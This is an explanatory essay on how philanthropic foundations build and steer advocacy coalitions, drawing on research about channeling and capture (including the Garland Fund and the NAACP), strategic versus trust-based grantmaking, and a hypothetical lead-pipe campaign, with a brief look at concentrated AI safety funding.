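# How philanthropic foundations build and shape advocacy coalitions

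## What a foundation is and how it can shape a movement

A philanthropic foundation is an organization that holds private wealth and gives it away for public purposes. Some foundations run their own programs, but most make grants to other organizations, such as universities, hospitals and groups that try to change laws or public opinion. The modern foundation took shape in the United States in the late nineteenth century. Earlier donors had usually left money to a single institution. In *Beyond Channeling and Professionalization*, the sociologist Edward Walker describes how magnates such as Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller instead put their fortunes into funds with broad purposes, whose priorities could change with conditions. American foundations have since funded the civil rights, women's rights and environmental movements, and conservative foundations have become prominent since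 the 1970s.

### Where the money comes from and who decides

US tax law divides charities into private foundations and public charities. According to the IRS (the federal tax agency), a private foundation typically has a single major source of money, usually a family or a company, and mostly makes grants. A public charity either belongs to a listed type, such as a church, school or hospital, or raises money from many sources. A donor's gift to a foundation usually becomes an endowment, which the foundation invests so it can make grants indefinitely. Federal rules require the foundation to pay out about 5 percent of its assets each year, and its operating costs count toward that figure. An endowed foundation has no members, so it doesn't face the pressure to change or close that a membership group faces when its members quit.

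A foundation's board of trustees has the final say over grants, and the donor and the donor's relatives and friends may fill every seat. When the political theorist Rob Reich wrote about foundations for Boston Review in the early 2010s, the Gates Foundation's board consisted of Bill and Melinda Gates, Bill's father and the investor Warren Buffett. In almost all US states, trustees may move money from one cause to another whenever they like. At larger foundations, salaried program officers find and recommend grants, so a group seeking money may deal with only one or two people.

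Reich points out that a foundation, unlike a legislator or a company, has no voters who can remove it and no customers who can ruin it by shopping elsewhere. Its grantees know its work best, but they have little reason to criticize it while they hope for another grant. Richard Posner, a federal judge whom Reich quotes, called the perpetual foundation "a completely irresponsible institution, answerable to nobody." The public also bears part of the cost, since donors give largely untaxed money and the endowment then grows mostly untaxed. Reich puts the cost to the US Treasury of tax breaks for charitable giving of all kinds at about $53.7 billion in 2011.

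One reply to Reich, Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, argues that rich individuals have even more freedom than foundations because they need not disclose what they do, are not bound by foundations' lobbying limits, and get tax breaks of their own. This is a fair objection to singling out foundations, but it doesn't make them more accountable. Reich himself ultimately defends foundations, arguing that they can pay for things a majority would never vote for and can wait longer for results than a politician or a chief executive can. Both arguments apply fairly well to advocacy. An unpopular cause may need twenty years of rent and salaries before any legislature will consider it, and few other donors are that patient. But a foundation's trustees can also drop the cause in year twelve without explaining their decision to anyone.

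### The groups and the grants

An advocacy coalition is a set of separate organizations that coordinate to change a policy or a public norm. To see what a funder can do to one, suppose a state still has lead water pipes under its older streets, and five groups want a law forcing water companies to replace them within ten years.

An environmental law center in a five-member coalition has twelve staff, no members of its own and a budget that comes almost entirely from grants. It is a public charity, so it may lobby only up to a limit. A federation of churches is also a public charity, funded by its congregations. A tenants' league is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby without limit and do some election work. Its donors get no tax deduction, and it doesn't have to make their names public. A parents' group has three hundred volunteers but is not a legal entity. An established charity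 acts as its fiscal sponsor by receiving money for it and keeping its books, which makes the group a fiscally sponsored project. The fifth member, a plumbers' union, is funded by dues and expects its members to get the work.

A foundation on the other side of the country may never have heard of a state's advocacy groups. It can give money to a regranting intermediary, an organization that takes money from funders and passes it on as its own grants, and rely on the intermediary's staff to know which groups do good work.

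Grantmakers offer two basic kinds of grant. General operating support is money the recipient may spend on any part of its lawful work. A project grant pays for a described activity with its own budget. Many organizations receive both. Epoch AI's *Funders*, the research institute's list of larger donations it has received, shows $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centers and $22.7 million in general support in October 2026. Both came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mostly by Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

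The difference between operating support and a project grant matters most when plans change. If the governor unexpectedly calls a hearing on lead pipes, a law center with operating support can send three lawyers the next morning. A law center with a project grant for a report on water testing has to ask its program officer first, or find the lawyers' time somewhere else. Project grants appeal to foundations because they can tell their trustees exactly what the money bought. Grantmakers for Effective Organizations (GEO, 2021) advises funders to give flexible money, in adequate amounts, over the long term.

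### Six ways to change a coalition

Research on foundations and movements has focused on which groups get grants and how the grants affect them. Walker finds this too narrow, because foundations also give technical help, bring the public into campaigns, and set up new organizations or whole sectors from the top down. Foundations can shape a movement by choosing among existing groups, creating new ones, attaching conditions to their funding, bringing groups together, paying for shared research and strategy, and withdrawing their support.

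Suppose the foundation has $1 million a year for lead pipes, more than the five groups together spend on them. It gives all of it to the law center, which has audited accounts and a persuasive director. Within a year the center has a press officer and staff at every hearing, and its lawyers are drafting the bill, though the coalition never voted to put them in charge. The tenants' main demand, that landlords may not raise rents to recover the cost of new plumbing, moves to an appendix. If the money had gone to the tenants' league, the rent clause would have been on page one, and some of the churches, whose congregations include landlords, might have left. In *Social movement coalitions*, a review of the research, Van Dyke and Amos (2017) warn that a large gap in resources makes a coalition risky for its poorer members, because the richer partner may try to take control, or the others may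 believe it is trying to, which also causes conflict.

Sometimes a funder wants a group that does not exist. None of the five groups can speak as doctors, so the foundation pays for a network of pediatricians. If four hundred of them join and elect a board, legislators will hear from people they trust on children's health. But if the network never grows beyond a director and a website, the coalition has gained a sixth member in name only, with an employee whose job depends on the foundation. The two outcomes can look much the same from outside for the first year or so.

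A foundation can write conditions into a grant agreement or leave the grantee to guess them. It might offer the parents' group $80,000 on condition that the group sends quarterly accounts and stays away from street protests. The accounts alone may be too much for volunteers. A condition can also help the coalition's weaker members. For example, the foundation could withhold the law center's second payment until it gives tenants and parents seats on the drafting committee. Unwritten conditions are harder to see until someone breaks one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on the long-term survival of humanity, withdrew a grant recommendation in October 2026 over the recipient's public statements, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). ORS Impact's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025), a literature review for a foundation that supports criminal justice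 coalitions, repeats a warning against letting money set a coalition's goals.

Convening costs little and can matter a lot. The foundation books a hotel for two days, pays for travel and invites all five groups and the water companies, but not the landlords. Van Dyke and Amos rate "bridge builders," people with ties to several organizations, among the strongest influences on whether a coalition forms. In one study they cite, past collaboration and the personal connections of five activists explained which groups joined a coalition against the Iraq war. The meeting can create such ties between a plumber and a pastor who would otherwise never have met. But the foundation also chooses the guests and sets the agenda, and people who hope for grants are reluctant to tell it that the agenda is wrong.

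A foundation can influence a coalition's priorities by funding shared research and strategy, even though these look like the most neutral things it could pay for. No single group could afford a statewide map of lead pipes, a poll, and a coordinator who works for all five groups. ORS Impact reports that coalitions benefit from a well-resourced central body that can act without waiting for unanimous consent. Suppose the poll finds that voters respond to children's health but not to rents. The coordinator could reasonably build the campaign around children's health, and the tenants' concerns would lose priority without the groups debating it. Whoever chose the poll's questions would have strongly influenced that decision.

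Then the foundation's new president prefers early education, and the foundation ends its grants for lead pipes after a year's notice. The law center lays off the coordinator and half its lawyers. The union and the churches carry on at their old level because the foundation never funded them. A director who expects a grant to end may spend its last year looking for a new funder and rewriting the group's aims to suit one.

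### Breadth and durability

Breadth is one of two properties of a coalition that come up in nearly every argument about how funders affect it. It measures how many constituencies with different interests and politics the coalition contains. A constituency is a group with its own members and interests, such as a union, a church or a parents' association. The lead-pipe coalition has five organizations but only four constituencies, because the law center has no members. Adding four more law centers would nearly double the number of organizations without adding breadth.

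Breadth does seem to help coalitions, though the evidence is mixed. In *Power to the Partners*, Dwidar (2025) compared more than 1,700 coalitions working for social and economic justice in US national politics, and found that the successful ones combined members of diverse backgrounds and specialties with a structure that helped them learn and adapt. Dwidar acknowledges that some earlier studies found that working in coalition made no difference to policy, or was even associated with worse results. It is also hard to tell from such comparisons whether breadth causes success, because an issue that was always going to be popular will attract varied allies and win more often, whatever the allies contribute. Breadth can also make coalitions harder to run. ORS Impact cites a review in which coalitions of similar members coordinated more easily and sometimes had higher participation.

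Members of a broad coalition can join for different reasons. Van Dyke and Amos describe the American campaign for clean food in the late nineteenth century, in which farmers feared eastern big business, temperance women thought impure food led to drink, and a consumers' league wanted to protect the household. These different reasons helped broaden the alliance. This works best when the partners have limited contact, because groups that meet weekly and plan joint events need more similar beliefs. A foundation that pays for constant joint meetings may therefore make a broad coalition harder to hold together.

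A coalition is durable if it keeps working after its main funder, its first goal or its political opening is gone. The lead-pipe groups would be durable if they kept working after the grants ended, the law passed or a hostile governor took office. Real coalitions have failed in each of these circumstances. In a study that Van Dyke and Amos summarize, a network of unions and environmental groups in Wisconsin lasted ten years with staff and communications supplied by the unions. The decline of those resources was integral to its collapse, along with ideological differences and poor communication. An American antiwar coalition dissolved after the Democrats won the White House, because many of its members had seen Republican leadership as the problem.

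Some alliances form to stop one bill and sensibly disband once they have stopped it, so durability is not always good. The lead-pipe coalition has more reason to last, because a law with a ten-year deadline needs somebody to check in year six whether the water companies are replacing the pipes.

### Why the question arises for AI safety

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes technical research and advocacy for laws and standards. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, for example, asks for projects that "help mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI." The field's funding comes from few sources. Manifund, an online funding platform, estimates that Coefficient Giving donated $409 million in 2025, about 72 percent of the total for the funders it lists. These figures are best guesses with some double counting, and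 other funders expect to give far more in 2026. Still, a change of mind at one grantmaker could affect a large part of the field at once. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* argues that additional donors would help build a more effective coalition and could support groups that its main donor is not well placed to fund.

### The order of a funder's decisions

A foundation that wants to build a coalition has to decide early how much of the strategy to write itself and how much to leave to the people it funds. If it wants a plan for the whole field, someone has to write it, and lawyers have to say which parts the foundation's money may pay for. The foundation can then choose existing groups or start new ones, and look for other funders to share the cost. It has to decide whether to pay the groups directly or through a sponsor or intermediary, and how openly to associate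 itself with the work. After some years, the trustees will ask whether the grants achieved anything, and eventually they will want to end the funding.

A foundation should consider its eventual exit when it makes its first grant. If it expects to leave in five years, it should help the law center find other donors in the first year, while the center still has the staff to look for them.

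## What research shows about the effect of grants on a movement's aims and membership

Movements that attract foundation money often grow more moderate and more professional, but it is hard to tell whether the money is the cause. A foundation may have chosen groups that were already changing in this way, or a group's leaders may have written the proposal the foundation wanted and then used the grant for their own plans.

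The harshest charge against foundations is co-optation, the deliberate use of grants to tame critics. Bhargava (2026), in *A Lightning Strike of a Lineage*, describes opponents of philanthropy who believe that foundations "purposely thwart systemic change." Channeling is the steering of a movement toward moderate, professional groups because funders support those groups, whether or not they intend to tame the movement. If twenty foundations each prefer applicants with audited accounts, those applicants will grow and the rest won't, and the movement will shift even if no group has changed its aims. Movement capture, a term from the political scientist Megan Ming Francis, occurs when a funder uses its money to change what an individual organization works on.

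### Grants to the civil rights movement followed the protests

In the 1970s the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that professional organizations, with paid staff and outside money, accounted for much of the activism of the 1960s. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested this idea on the Black civil rights movement in *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), comparing the timing of movement events reported in newspapers with the timing of funding. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides on this research, the protests came before the funding. Funding declined after 1973, once the disruption had died down.

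This timing makes it hard to argue that foundations started the movement, but they could still have changed it later. Their grants favored the more moderate organizations, especially after the mid-1960s, and Jenkins and Eckert concluded that the money had channeled the movement. They found less evidence of co-optation. Some grants went to groups well known for militancy, apparently to help them, and the money did not seem to distract the movement from Black Power's more militant agenda.

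"Moderate" in this research refers largely to methods. Minkoff (1995) separates protest, which works outside official institutions, from advocacy, which uses routine channels to influence the people who run those institutions. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) is an example of a protest organization, and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) is an example of an advocacy organization.

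Foundations could have produced the pattern that Jenkins and Eckert found without influencing any group. If they picked organizations that were already moderate, those organizations would have grown while the militant ones stayed poor. Waves of protest also tend to subside on their own. Totals of grants and protests can't separate these explanations very well, so a researcher needs to know what a particular group wanted before and after its first grant.

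Professional groups can also help their movements. The lecture slides summarize a study of pro-choice organizations by the sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg, who found that professional staff shifted groups toward conventional tactics but kept them stable in bad times and made coalitions easier to form. A group with paid staff can send someone to coalition meetings every month.

Herbert Haines studied how radicals in the civil rights movement affected the income of moderates. His 1984 article and a later book use funding figures for seven organizations, ranging from the moderate National Urban League to the radical SNCC. Funding for the movement as a whole, and for moderates in particular, rose between the early 1950s and 1970, and Haines concluded that militancy had increased it. This is a positive radical flank effect, in which a more extreme group makes a moderate one look like the safer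 partner. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) cite a similar finding from the Texas women's movement, where moderates gained access to political elites by publicly distancing themselves from radicals.

Haines's data are limited. A review in Southern Changes notes many gaps in the income figures, and Haines admitted that the gaps made his argument imperfect. The Urban League was also so much richer than the other organizations that a chart including it needs a scale more than four times as tall, so any total depends heavily on its income. The moderates had other reasons to prosper in those years, since Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965, and donors like to give to groups that are succeeding.

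Still, funding fell after the disruption faded, as one would expect if Haines was right. A foundation that funds only the moderates in a coalition may be relying on radicals it would never support. If the radicals disappear, other donors may lose interest in the moderates.

### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

*The Price of Civil Rights* (Francis, 2019) provides the kind of before-and-after record that Jenkins and Eckert lacked, though for only one organization. In its early decades the NAACP worked mainly to end lynching and mob violence. It pushed an anti-lynching bill through the House of Representatives, but the bill died in the Senate. In *Moore v. Dempsey* (1923) it persuaded the Supreme Court that a trial dominated by a mob is not fair. After 1930 it turned to segregated schools, and that campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Court ruled school segregation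 unconstitutional.

The NAACP's biggest funder at the time of the change was the American Fund for Public Service, better known as the Garland Fund. Charles Garland, a Harvard undergraduate, had refused an inheritance of about $1 million because he objected to private property. Roger Baldwin, the founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to give it to a board of socialists, labor organizers and other radicals, which began making grants in 1922. Its first grants included $2,500 and then $865.50 for the NAACP's anti-lynching publicity.

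Francis read the minutes of the NAACP's board from 1911 to 1940 and coded how often they dealt with racial violence, labor, education and voting. Racial violence was the most frequent of these topics in every year up to 1931. Discussion of education then rose sharply.

The Fund had changed its rules shortly before. Garland had told the directors not to use conditions or promises to control any group's policy, and for years they only responded to applications. But by May 1929 the money was running low, and the treasurer, Morris Ernst, complained that hardly any project aroused enthusiasm. The board stopped accepting applications and decided to pay only for projects that its own members or committees sponsored. A committee of three then designed a program for the NAACP. In its October 1929 draft, the committee asked for roughly $300,000 and allotted $10,000 to fighting lynching, the smallest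 item. The May 1930 plan was a request for $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railroad cars, juries and housing, with nothing for fighting lynching. The board approved it by six votes to five.

In letters from March 1930, Ernst of the Garland Fund scolded the NAACP's Walter White for being slow with cost estimates. White replied that he would provide whatever Ernst wanted if Ernst would say what it was, and later sent a draft with the remark "I have no pride of authorship." Francis reads the delay as quiet resistance by White, who needed the money too much to refuse. Before the Garland Fund, no foundation or large donor had given to the NAACP, which wealthy people considered too radical. Francis argues that capture is most likely in this situation, when an organization is young or short of money and has few other funders.

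The letters show a grantee writing what its funder asked for, but in the passages Francis quotes, Ernst never asks for work on schools. The counts from the minutes don't show who first thought of that work either, because a board that has just won the biggest grant in its history will spend its meetings on whatever the grant pays for.

The main rival account, *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* by the legal historian John Fabian Witt (2022), argues that the turn to education came largely from the NAACP's own leaders, who had economic reasons for it. W. E. B. Du Bois, the editor of the NAACP's magazine *The Crisis*, first raised the subject when he applied to the Fund for money to study unequal schools in the South. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and also sat on the Fund's board, told Baldwin that helping Black schools would bring Black workers into the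 industrial and labor world. The Fund's directors cared mostly about unions, and a decade of paying for strikes had gone badly. *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (Ernst, 2020) summarizes Witt's position in an earlier exchange with Francis as being that the NAACP's leaders subtly co-opted the Fund's resources for an agenda they already had.

Johnson's double role makes the case hard to settle. In 1924 he gave the Fund five recommendations, with aid for the campaign against lynching first and a study of school funding last. Francis treats the schools item as an afterthought that played to the Fund's interests. But Johnson included it, and five years later he was one of the three committee members who designed the new program. It's also hard to know how much of his labor argument he believed, since he was making it to people whose money he wanted.

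The amounts of money support Witt's account. Because of the stock market crash, the Fund paid barely $30,000 of its $100,000 grant, yet the NAACP and later its Legal Defense Fund continued the school cases for a quarter of a century. A group that was only following the grant would probably have stopped when the money ran out. But a first grant can influence an organization's direction even after the money is gone, because by then the organization has hired lawyers and learned how to win a particular kind of case.

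The crash also caused some of the narrowing that critics attribute to the Fund's preferences. By 1933 the directors would approve only $10,000, and White protested that issues the NAACP cared about were disappearing from the plan. In 1934 the NAACP's own counsel, Charles Hamilton Houston, decided that the money could support a national campaign on schools or transportation but not both, and he chose schools.

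Francis accepts that the NAACP was partly acting strategically to survive, but she thinks this explanation hides how unequal the bargain was, since white directors controlled the money and Black leaders had nowhere else to get it. She also concedes that the NAACP never entirely abandoned its campaign against lynching and kept working for a bill in Congress.

The argument resumed when Witt published a book on the Fund in 2025. *The Radical Fund Behind Brown* (2025), a review of the book, dismisses as "facile" the view that the schools campaign was a middle-class project of elite lawyers and philanthropists, and points to its connections with a labor college and the union of sleeping-car porters. Those connections show that the campaign's roots extended beyond its lawyers, but not who chose to focus on schools rather than lynching. In *Ten Arguments in Radical Fund Part 2* (2025), Witt notes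 that the Fund's dealings with the NAACP have become a prime example for people who think funders derail movements.

The Fund probably decided what it would pay for, and the NAACP's leaders found something among those things that they could use. This is a weaker claim than capture, but the Fund's influence would still have mattered to anyone who thought lynching should come first. The case also shows that a funder can redirect a group without wanting to make it moderate. Garland himself objected to the NAACP grants because he thought they were not radical enough.

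Grossmann, the host of a Niskanen Center podcast, pairs Francis's research with Erica Kohl-Arenas's work on philanthropy and the farm workers' movement of Cesar Chavez and Dolores Huerta. In both cases, funders and organizers visibly wanted different things. Such cases can't establish how common capture is, because grants that cover routine expenses and change nothing rarely become the subject of a book.

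### How foundations built forest certification

Tim Bartley's *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* (2007) examines foundation support for a whole set of organizations involved in forest certification. Under this system, independent auditors check how a company manages its forests and let it label its wood if it passes. Environmental groups and their allies set up the best-known scheme, the Forest Stewardship Council, in 1993. Bartley argues that foundations coordinated their grants to build a field around certification, funding both the organizations that ran it and campaigners who pressed companies to buy certified wood.

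A foundation working this way can fund radical groups without having to moderate them. Protesters outside a hardware chain create demand for a certification label, and certifiers offer a standard the chain can agree to. Each group can keep its own style, but the foundations' project shapes their shared goal. Groups that want a logging ban or a treaty may find that the meetings and funding are devoted to certification instead.

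The strongest rival explanation is that environmentalists had already turned to markets on their own. Boycotts of tropical timber were under way in the 1980s, and governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the Rio summit in 1992. Foundations may have joined an effort that activists had chosen because the alternatives had failed. Even if so, coordinated grants could have made certification much bigger than it would otherwise have been and left less support for other approaches.

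### Signs that a funder is narrowing a coalition

When a coalition's newest members all have a small office, a professional staff and supporters who send money but never meet, the funder may be multiplying one kind of group. The coalition then loses some of the advantages of variety. According to the lecture slides on the work of Luther Gerlach and Virginia Hine, different groups can appeal to different constituencies and keep opponents off balance by making different, even inconsistent, demands. But tax and reporting rules also push nonprofits toward the same form, and groups organized the same way still add breadth if they answer to different constituencies, such as nurses and farmers.

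Goals that match a foundation's grant categories are a more direct warning sign of funder influence. Matthew Nisbet and Theda Skocpol have raised related concerns about climate philanthropy. An organizer writing in The Forge describes a press conference that seemed harmless but distracted a coalition from ideas it had developed in its own state, which everyone involved expected to work better. A match alone is weak evidence of that influence, because foundations also copy their categories from groups they admire. To check which came first, a coalition can compare its members' plans from the two years before a grant with those from the two years after, much as Francis did with the NAACP's minutes.

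A grant's effect on membership is clearest when members leave over a disagreement with the funder, although people rarely leave for only one reason. Du Bois complained in 1930 that the Garland Fund's directors meant to exclude *The Crisis* from the new grant. White answered that he had included the magazine in his draft, but that it was no longer in the plan when it reached the board. Du Bois resigned from the NAACP in 1934, but by then he had quarreled with its board about many other matters.

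Members may stay in a coalition even when they are unhappy with it. In the lead-pipe coalition, the law center might dislike the foundation's plan as much as the tenants' league does but stay because it depends on grants. The union and the churches don't depend on grants, so if they start missing meetings, the foundation should find out why before it funds another law center.

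## Deciding how far to direct grantees

A foundation that wants lead pipes removed can write the plan itself and pay groups to carry out parts of it, or it can choose groups it trusts and let them plan. Most large foundations do some of both, and grantmakers have argued for decades about the right balance.

### Three ways to run the grants

In strategic philanthropy, the funder sets the goal, the measures of progress and the theory of change, which is an account of how the work is supposed to produce the result. In trust-based philanthropy, the funder gives long, unrestricted support and leaves strategy to the grantees. Emergent grantmaking means revising the strategy continually as grantees and events change. In their usual forms, the three work like this:

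| | Strategic | Trust-based | Emergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the theory of change | The funder, after research and consultation | Each grantee, for its own work | Funder and grantees, in drafts they expect to change |
| Typical grant | A project grant for one part of the plan | Several years of operating support | No standard form; the funder may hold money back for openings |
| Reporting | Progress against set targets | A conversation, or the grantee's ordinary annual report | Frequent joint reviews |
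| When events break the plan | The grantee asks the funder to amend the grant | The grantee changes course and tells the funder afterwards | Both sides meet and rewrite the plan |

Grants often combine these approaches, and even an unrestricted grant can come with a good deal of direction. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Smart Money* describes "negotiated general operating support," in which the funder and the organization agree on a plan, its outcomes and a way to assess them. The money then supports the whole organization, which has considerable freedom in carrying out the plan.

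### The case for a funder's strategy, and Harvey's regret

Paul Brest, a former president of the Hewlett Foundation, and Hal Harvey, who runs the climate policy group Energy Innovation, argued for strategic philanthropy in their book *Money Well Spent*. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, the consultant Mark Kramer summarized Brest's framework as defining clear objectives, choosing the most promising evidence-based strategies, and monitoring results to correct course. Kramer found it hard to imagine how anyone with a goal could object to this approach.

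Brest also wants funders to consider expected return. If a $2 million campaign has a 10 percent chance of winning a law worth $100 million to the public, its expected benefit is $10 million, so it is a good bet even though it will probably fail. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Strategic Philanthropy and Its Discontents* concedes that funders can seldom be confident about such probabilities, but argues that estimating expected return still gives them some sense of whether to try. It also treats planning and evaluation as costs that are justified only if they are likely to improve the work.

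A funder with a strategy can look across many grantees and turn down good ideas that don't fit. But several funders, each with a sensible strategy, can keep a grantee they share from following its own best plan. Brest and Harvey, in *Grants Can Create Dysfunction at Charities*, describe Clasp, a nonprofit that helps countries write energy standards for appliances. Its best plan would be to pursue the most energy-hungry products in the largest countries that welcome its help. But each funder wanted a particular country, product or timetable, so Clasp had some 50 separate projects and missed opportunities that its chief executive could see.

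In 2016 Harvey published the article "Why I Regret Pushing Strategic Philanthropy." Nonprofit AF's *How "strategic philanthropy" has harmed our sector* quotes passages in which he blames the concept for creating "delusions of omniscience in many program officers," who came to see themselves as the source of ideas as well as money. He thought they lacked the experience and relationships that grantees had. Some funders had stopped giving operating support, and others had pushed nonprofits into new strategies that went badly.

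Harvey gave up less than the title suggests. He lost confidence in how foundations were applying the idea, but he still thought a funder should have a strategy. Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Strategic Philanthropy Crowd*, a scornful reply, criticizes him for admitting only to "good intentions, badly applied" by other people. When the second edition of *Money Well Spent* appeared, he and Brest said it still strongly advocated strategic philanthropy, combined with deep respect for grantees.

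Brest and Harvey recommend that a foundation consult widely before it settles on a strategy, then write a draft that states what it will and won't fund. They advise sending the draft to 10 or 20 of the smartest people the foundation has met, then revising and publishing it. If the foundation then finds a group whose strategy is mostly the same as its own, they recommend giving that group a large, multiyear general-support grant.

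This would help a funder who lacks knowledge more than one who intimidates grantees. Nonprofit AF tells funders that grantees have been lying to them. Brest and Harvey acknowledge the problem and suggest that funders visit grantees' offices to listen and make clear that no grant is under discussion, but a director with a payroll to meet will probably assume that a grant is at stake.

### Kramer's two attacks

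A different criticism came from the consulting firm FSG, which had helped hundreds of funders. In *Strategic Philanthropy for a Complex World*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Kania, Kramer and Russell (2014) admitted that the results had often disappointed them. They argued that strategic funders expected outcomes to follow from a predictable chain of causes. This locked funders into a rigid agenda for several years, while the chance of reaching any given outcome, and whether it was even worth pursuing, kept changing. They wrote that their earlier advice worked for simple and even complicated problems but not for complex ones, for which they proposed emergent strategy.

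Few of those who replied to the article defended rigid plans. Kenneth Prewitt was dismayed that anyone still needed to say something so obvious. Darren Walker of the Ford Foundation called the choice between "strategic" and "undisciplined" grantmakers a false one. Katherine Fulton said the article only hinted at what a funder would need in order to work this way. Jodi Nelson observed that critics had long made the same complaint about the log frame, a planning grid that aid donors adopted in the 1990s, and that donors everywhere still used it. Rigid plans may persist because trustees prefer a plan they can read.

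Ten years later Kramer went much further. With the writer and donor Steve Phillips, he argued in Stanford Social Innovation Review that strategic philanthropy had been "astonishingly ineffective" against society's most urgent problems. US charitable giving rose from $55 billion in 1980 to $485 billion in 2022, a large increase even after inflation, while the poverty rate hardly moved. Kramer and Phillips want funders to pay for voter engagement, cash payments to poor people, and groups in which people help each other reach goals they chose themselves. They say this goes beyond trust-based philanthropy, which leaves decisions to nonprofits.

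Nelson returned to the argument in Stanford Social Innovation Review with Fay Twersky, a colleague at the Arthur M. Blank Family Foundation. They call this picture of strategic philanthropy almost a caricature. They list successes that foundations helped bring about, including the end of apartheid and same-sex marriage in the United States, and point out that strategic funders paid for a long-running study of the cash payments Kramer now favors. Ruth Levine (2024), in *Friday Notes, May 31, 2024*, complained that people use the term "strategic philanthropy" too loosely for it to mean anything. The Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), which studies and advises funders, noted that Kramer had by then promoted four approaches, often in direct tension.

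The poverty rate is a bad test of what philanthropy achieves, because by Kramer and Phillips's own figures only about $150 billion of annual giving goes directly to problems of this kind, and they accept that conditions might have been worse without it. The list of victories in the reply is equally weak evidence, since anyone can select successes. The argument also leaves open whether the foundation or the grantee should write the plan. Kramer and Phillips's main success story is the New Georgia Project, a grantee that had an extensive strategy of its own. It coordinated a network of voter groups for a decade, studied turnout closely, and kept detailed spreadsheets on the attitudes and demographics of voters in pivotal districts.

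### Trust, and what happened to Scott's grantees

The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project urges funders to give multiyear unrestricted grants, require less paperwork, and do their own research on applicants instead of making applicants do it for them. The reasoning is that people close to a problem know more about it than funders do, and can respond faster if they don't have to ask permission. In Carnegie Council's *Foundations Are Free to Innovate*, a former Carnegie Corporation officer recalls that organizations with large government grants still valued smaller sums from Carnegie because these had far fewer restrictions.

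The largest body of evidence comes from the gifts of MacKenzie Scott, who by early 2025 had given more than $19 billion to more than 2,000 organizations. The Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP) surveyed recipients in three successive years. In the first year, 277 of more than 700 nonprofits responded (Fortune, 2022). *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025) covers the last round, in which 813 of the 1,910 organizations invited responded. It also compares the tax filings of about 1,000 recipients with those of nonprofits of similar size, field and sources of income.

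Scott's median gift was $5 million, or 77 percent of the recipient's budget for the previous year, compared with a median grant of $123,000 from the larger foundations in CEP's data. Nearly 90 percent of recipients reported no negative consequences, although many foundation leaders expected trouble from gifts this big, above all a "funding cliff" when the money ran out. Only 7 percent of recipients expected a lot of difficulty covering continuing costs. Half said fundraising had become easier, while 7 percent said a funder had told them it was leaving because of Scott's gift. Two years after the gift, the median recipient had increased its spending by nearly 50 percent, compared with about 25 percent in the comparison group, and recipients held twice as many months of expenses in reserve.

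These good results come from a particular kind of organization. Scott's advisers looked for stable finances, experienced leaders and a record of several years, so the findings are weak evidence about a parents' group with no bookkeeper. Nonprofits given an extra $5 million can also be expected to have more in the bank. Even among organizations that received gifts in 2020, the median had spent only 60 percent of the money, so many could still face a shortfall when it ran out. More than half of those invited did not answer, and Smith Arrillaga and colleagues could not check whether unhappy recipients were less likely to respond. CEP received $10 million from Scott, although other donors paid for the study.

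Despite fears, big unrestricted gifts do not appear to wreck competent organizations, at least over the first few years. The study cannot show whether such gifts achieve more than directed grants of the same size, because its comparison nonprofits received no Scott gift.

### Freedom for each group does not produce a common demand

About 30 percent of the Scott recipients who responded described themselves as advocacy organizations. Of the respondents who reported program uses for the money, 43 percent had spent or would spend some of it on new collaborations or partnerships. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues do not report whether these partners agreed on what to ask for.

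Unrestricted money helps a membership group stay loyal to its members. A tenants' league can spend an operating grant on rents if its members care most about them, whereas a project grant for meetings about children's health takes up its only organizer's time. But unrestricted money also makes it easier for the group to leave the coalition. A league that can pay its own staff needs the law center less and has less reason to accept a compromise.

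Reaching agreement in a coalition takes work that no single member has much reason to pay for. In 2011 Kania and Kramer set out what they thought large collaborations need. Trialogue's *Is Strategic CSI Dead?* lists these needs as a common agenda, shared measurement, activities that reinforce each other, continuous communication and a "backbone" organization to manage it all. A funder can pay for the backbone and still let each group spend its own grant as it likes. The funder doesn't have to write the agenda too, though it will be tempted to. This is reasoning from how coalitions work, and testing it would require comparing coalitions funded in different ways.

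### Ten groups, $10 million and an election

Say the lead-pipe coalition has grown to ten groups. The pediatricians have joined the original five, along with a league of small-town mayors, a veterans' charity, a school safety group and a network of rural clinics. The tenants' league and the union receive their grants through charities they set up, which avoids some legal complications. A foundation has $2 million a year for five years.

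If the foundation takes the strategic route, it might decide that a bill with a ten-year deadline can pass in year three, provided eight members of a House committee hear about lead in their own districts. Each year it gives the law center $800,000 for research and another $300,000 for a shared coordinator and polls. The other nine groups get $100,000 each for public meetings in the eight districts. By the end of year one, all the groups are using the same map and message for the first time.

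In year two the House changes hands and five of the eight members lose their seats. The new committee chair opposes any deadline for water companies, but comes from a farming county whose towns can't afford new pipes. Nine groups now have grants to hold meetings in the wrong places. A program officer who acts quickly could amend the agreements by January and triple the mayors' grant, which no grantee could do, but a slower one might still be waiting for the trustees when the session ends. The foundation also has to decide whether its plan should drop the deadline in exchange for state aid to small towns, which the mayors would welcome but which might make the tenants leave the coalition.

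Under the trust-based approach, each group has $200,000 a year to use as it sees fit. Without asking the foundation, the mayors can call the new chair the morning after the election, the tenants can take their rent clause to city councils, and the parents can start testing school taps. But if one group asks the chair for state aid and another insists on a deadline, the chair may conclude that there is no coalition to bargain with. If every group gave up 5 percent of its grant, they would have $100,000 a year for a coordinator, but each has a reason to let the others pay. The foundation can't give the mayors more because it has promised all the money.

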